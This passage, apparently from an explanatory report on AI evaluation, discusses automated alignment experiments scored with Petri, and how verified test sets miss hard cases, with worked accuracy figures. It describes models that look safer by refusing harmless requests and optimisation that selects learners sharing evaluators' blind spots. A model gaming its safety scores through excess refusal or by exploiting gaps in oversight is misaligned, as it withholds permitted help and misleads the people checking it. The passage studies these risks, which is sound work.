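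In a larger experiment, the agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model for a week to reduce ten failures at once, using Petri scores as a guide. A model can look safer just by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model. The top version scored 48% but failed this check. The best version that passed scored 21.6%, and it passed by the narrowest possible margin. A search that strongly optimizes one measure will often end at the limit of another, so the developer should check the selected version again with new requests.

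Petri also guided an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is a validation score, so a fair comparison with the released model would require a separate audit.

### Cases that people can't check

Even an untouched test set gives misleading results if its verified examples differ from the ones that matter, as in the earlier example of web and medical code. Such a difference is likely when people can verify only the easier cases.

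Suppose the security engineers examined a random sample of snippets and could reach a verdict on 70% of them. The 500 verified snippets all come from that group. A learner that is right on 90% of the snippets the engineers can judge and 55% of the rest has a true accuracy of 79.5%, but it will score about 90% on the verified snippets. Verifying more snippets in the same way would make the developer more confident in the 90% figure without correcting it.

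Held-out feedback can make this worse. If a search raises accuracy on the checkable snippets to 95% and lowers it to 40% on the others, the test score rises by 5 points while true accuracy falls by 1. The result would look like an improvement even if the test were run perfectly and used only once.

The developer can at least record the share of snippets the engineers couldn't settle. If it is 30%, and the learner is right on 90% of the rest, its true accuracy is between 63% and 93%, ignoring sampling error. To narrow the range, the developer could choose a few unsettled snippets at random and pay for a much longer investigation of each.

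Cases that the engineers wrongly think they can judge are more dangerous. If they label a snippet secure because they missed a subtle flaw, a learner that finds the flaw loses a point. The outer loop will then select for learners that miss the same flaws as the engineers. New labels from the same engineers would repeat the mistake, so the validation and test scores would agree even though both were wrong.

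Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research faces this problem routinely. Many of its tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Researchers can't give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, and must judge how much the results mean. Training on easier tasks doesn't avoid the difficulty, because developers can only check whether the training carried over by measuring performance on the hard ones.

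Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so a 30-minute experiment won't reveal them.

Researchers can study the mismatch on tasks where a better judge exists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can assess but non-experts can't. A developer could guide training with labels from non-experts and then ask experts to assess the result. The difference between the non-experts' and experts' scores would indicate how much the non-experts had missed. They also suggest using research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends.

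These experiments still need someone who knows the right answer. In most fields, later events reveal it, as when an attacker exploits a flaw that the engineers missed. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment may not allow this kind of correction, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be the harm the tests were supposed to prevent.
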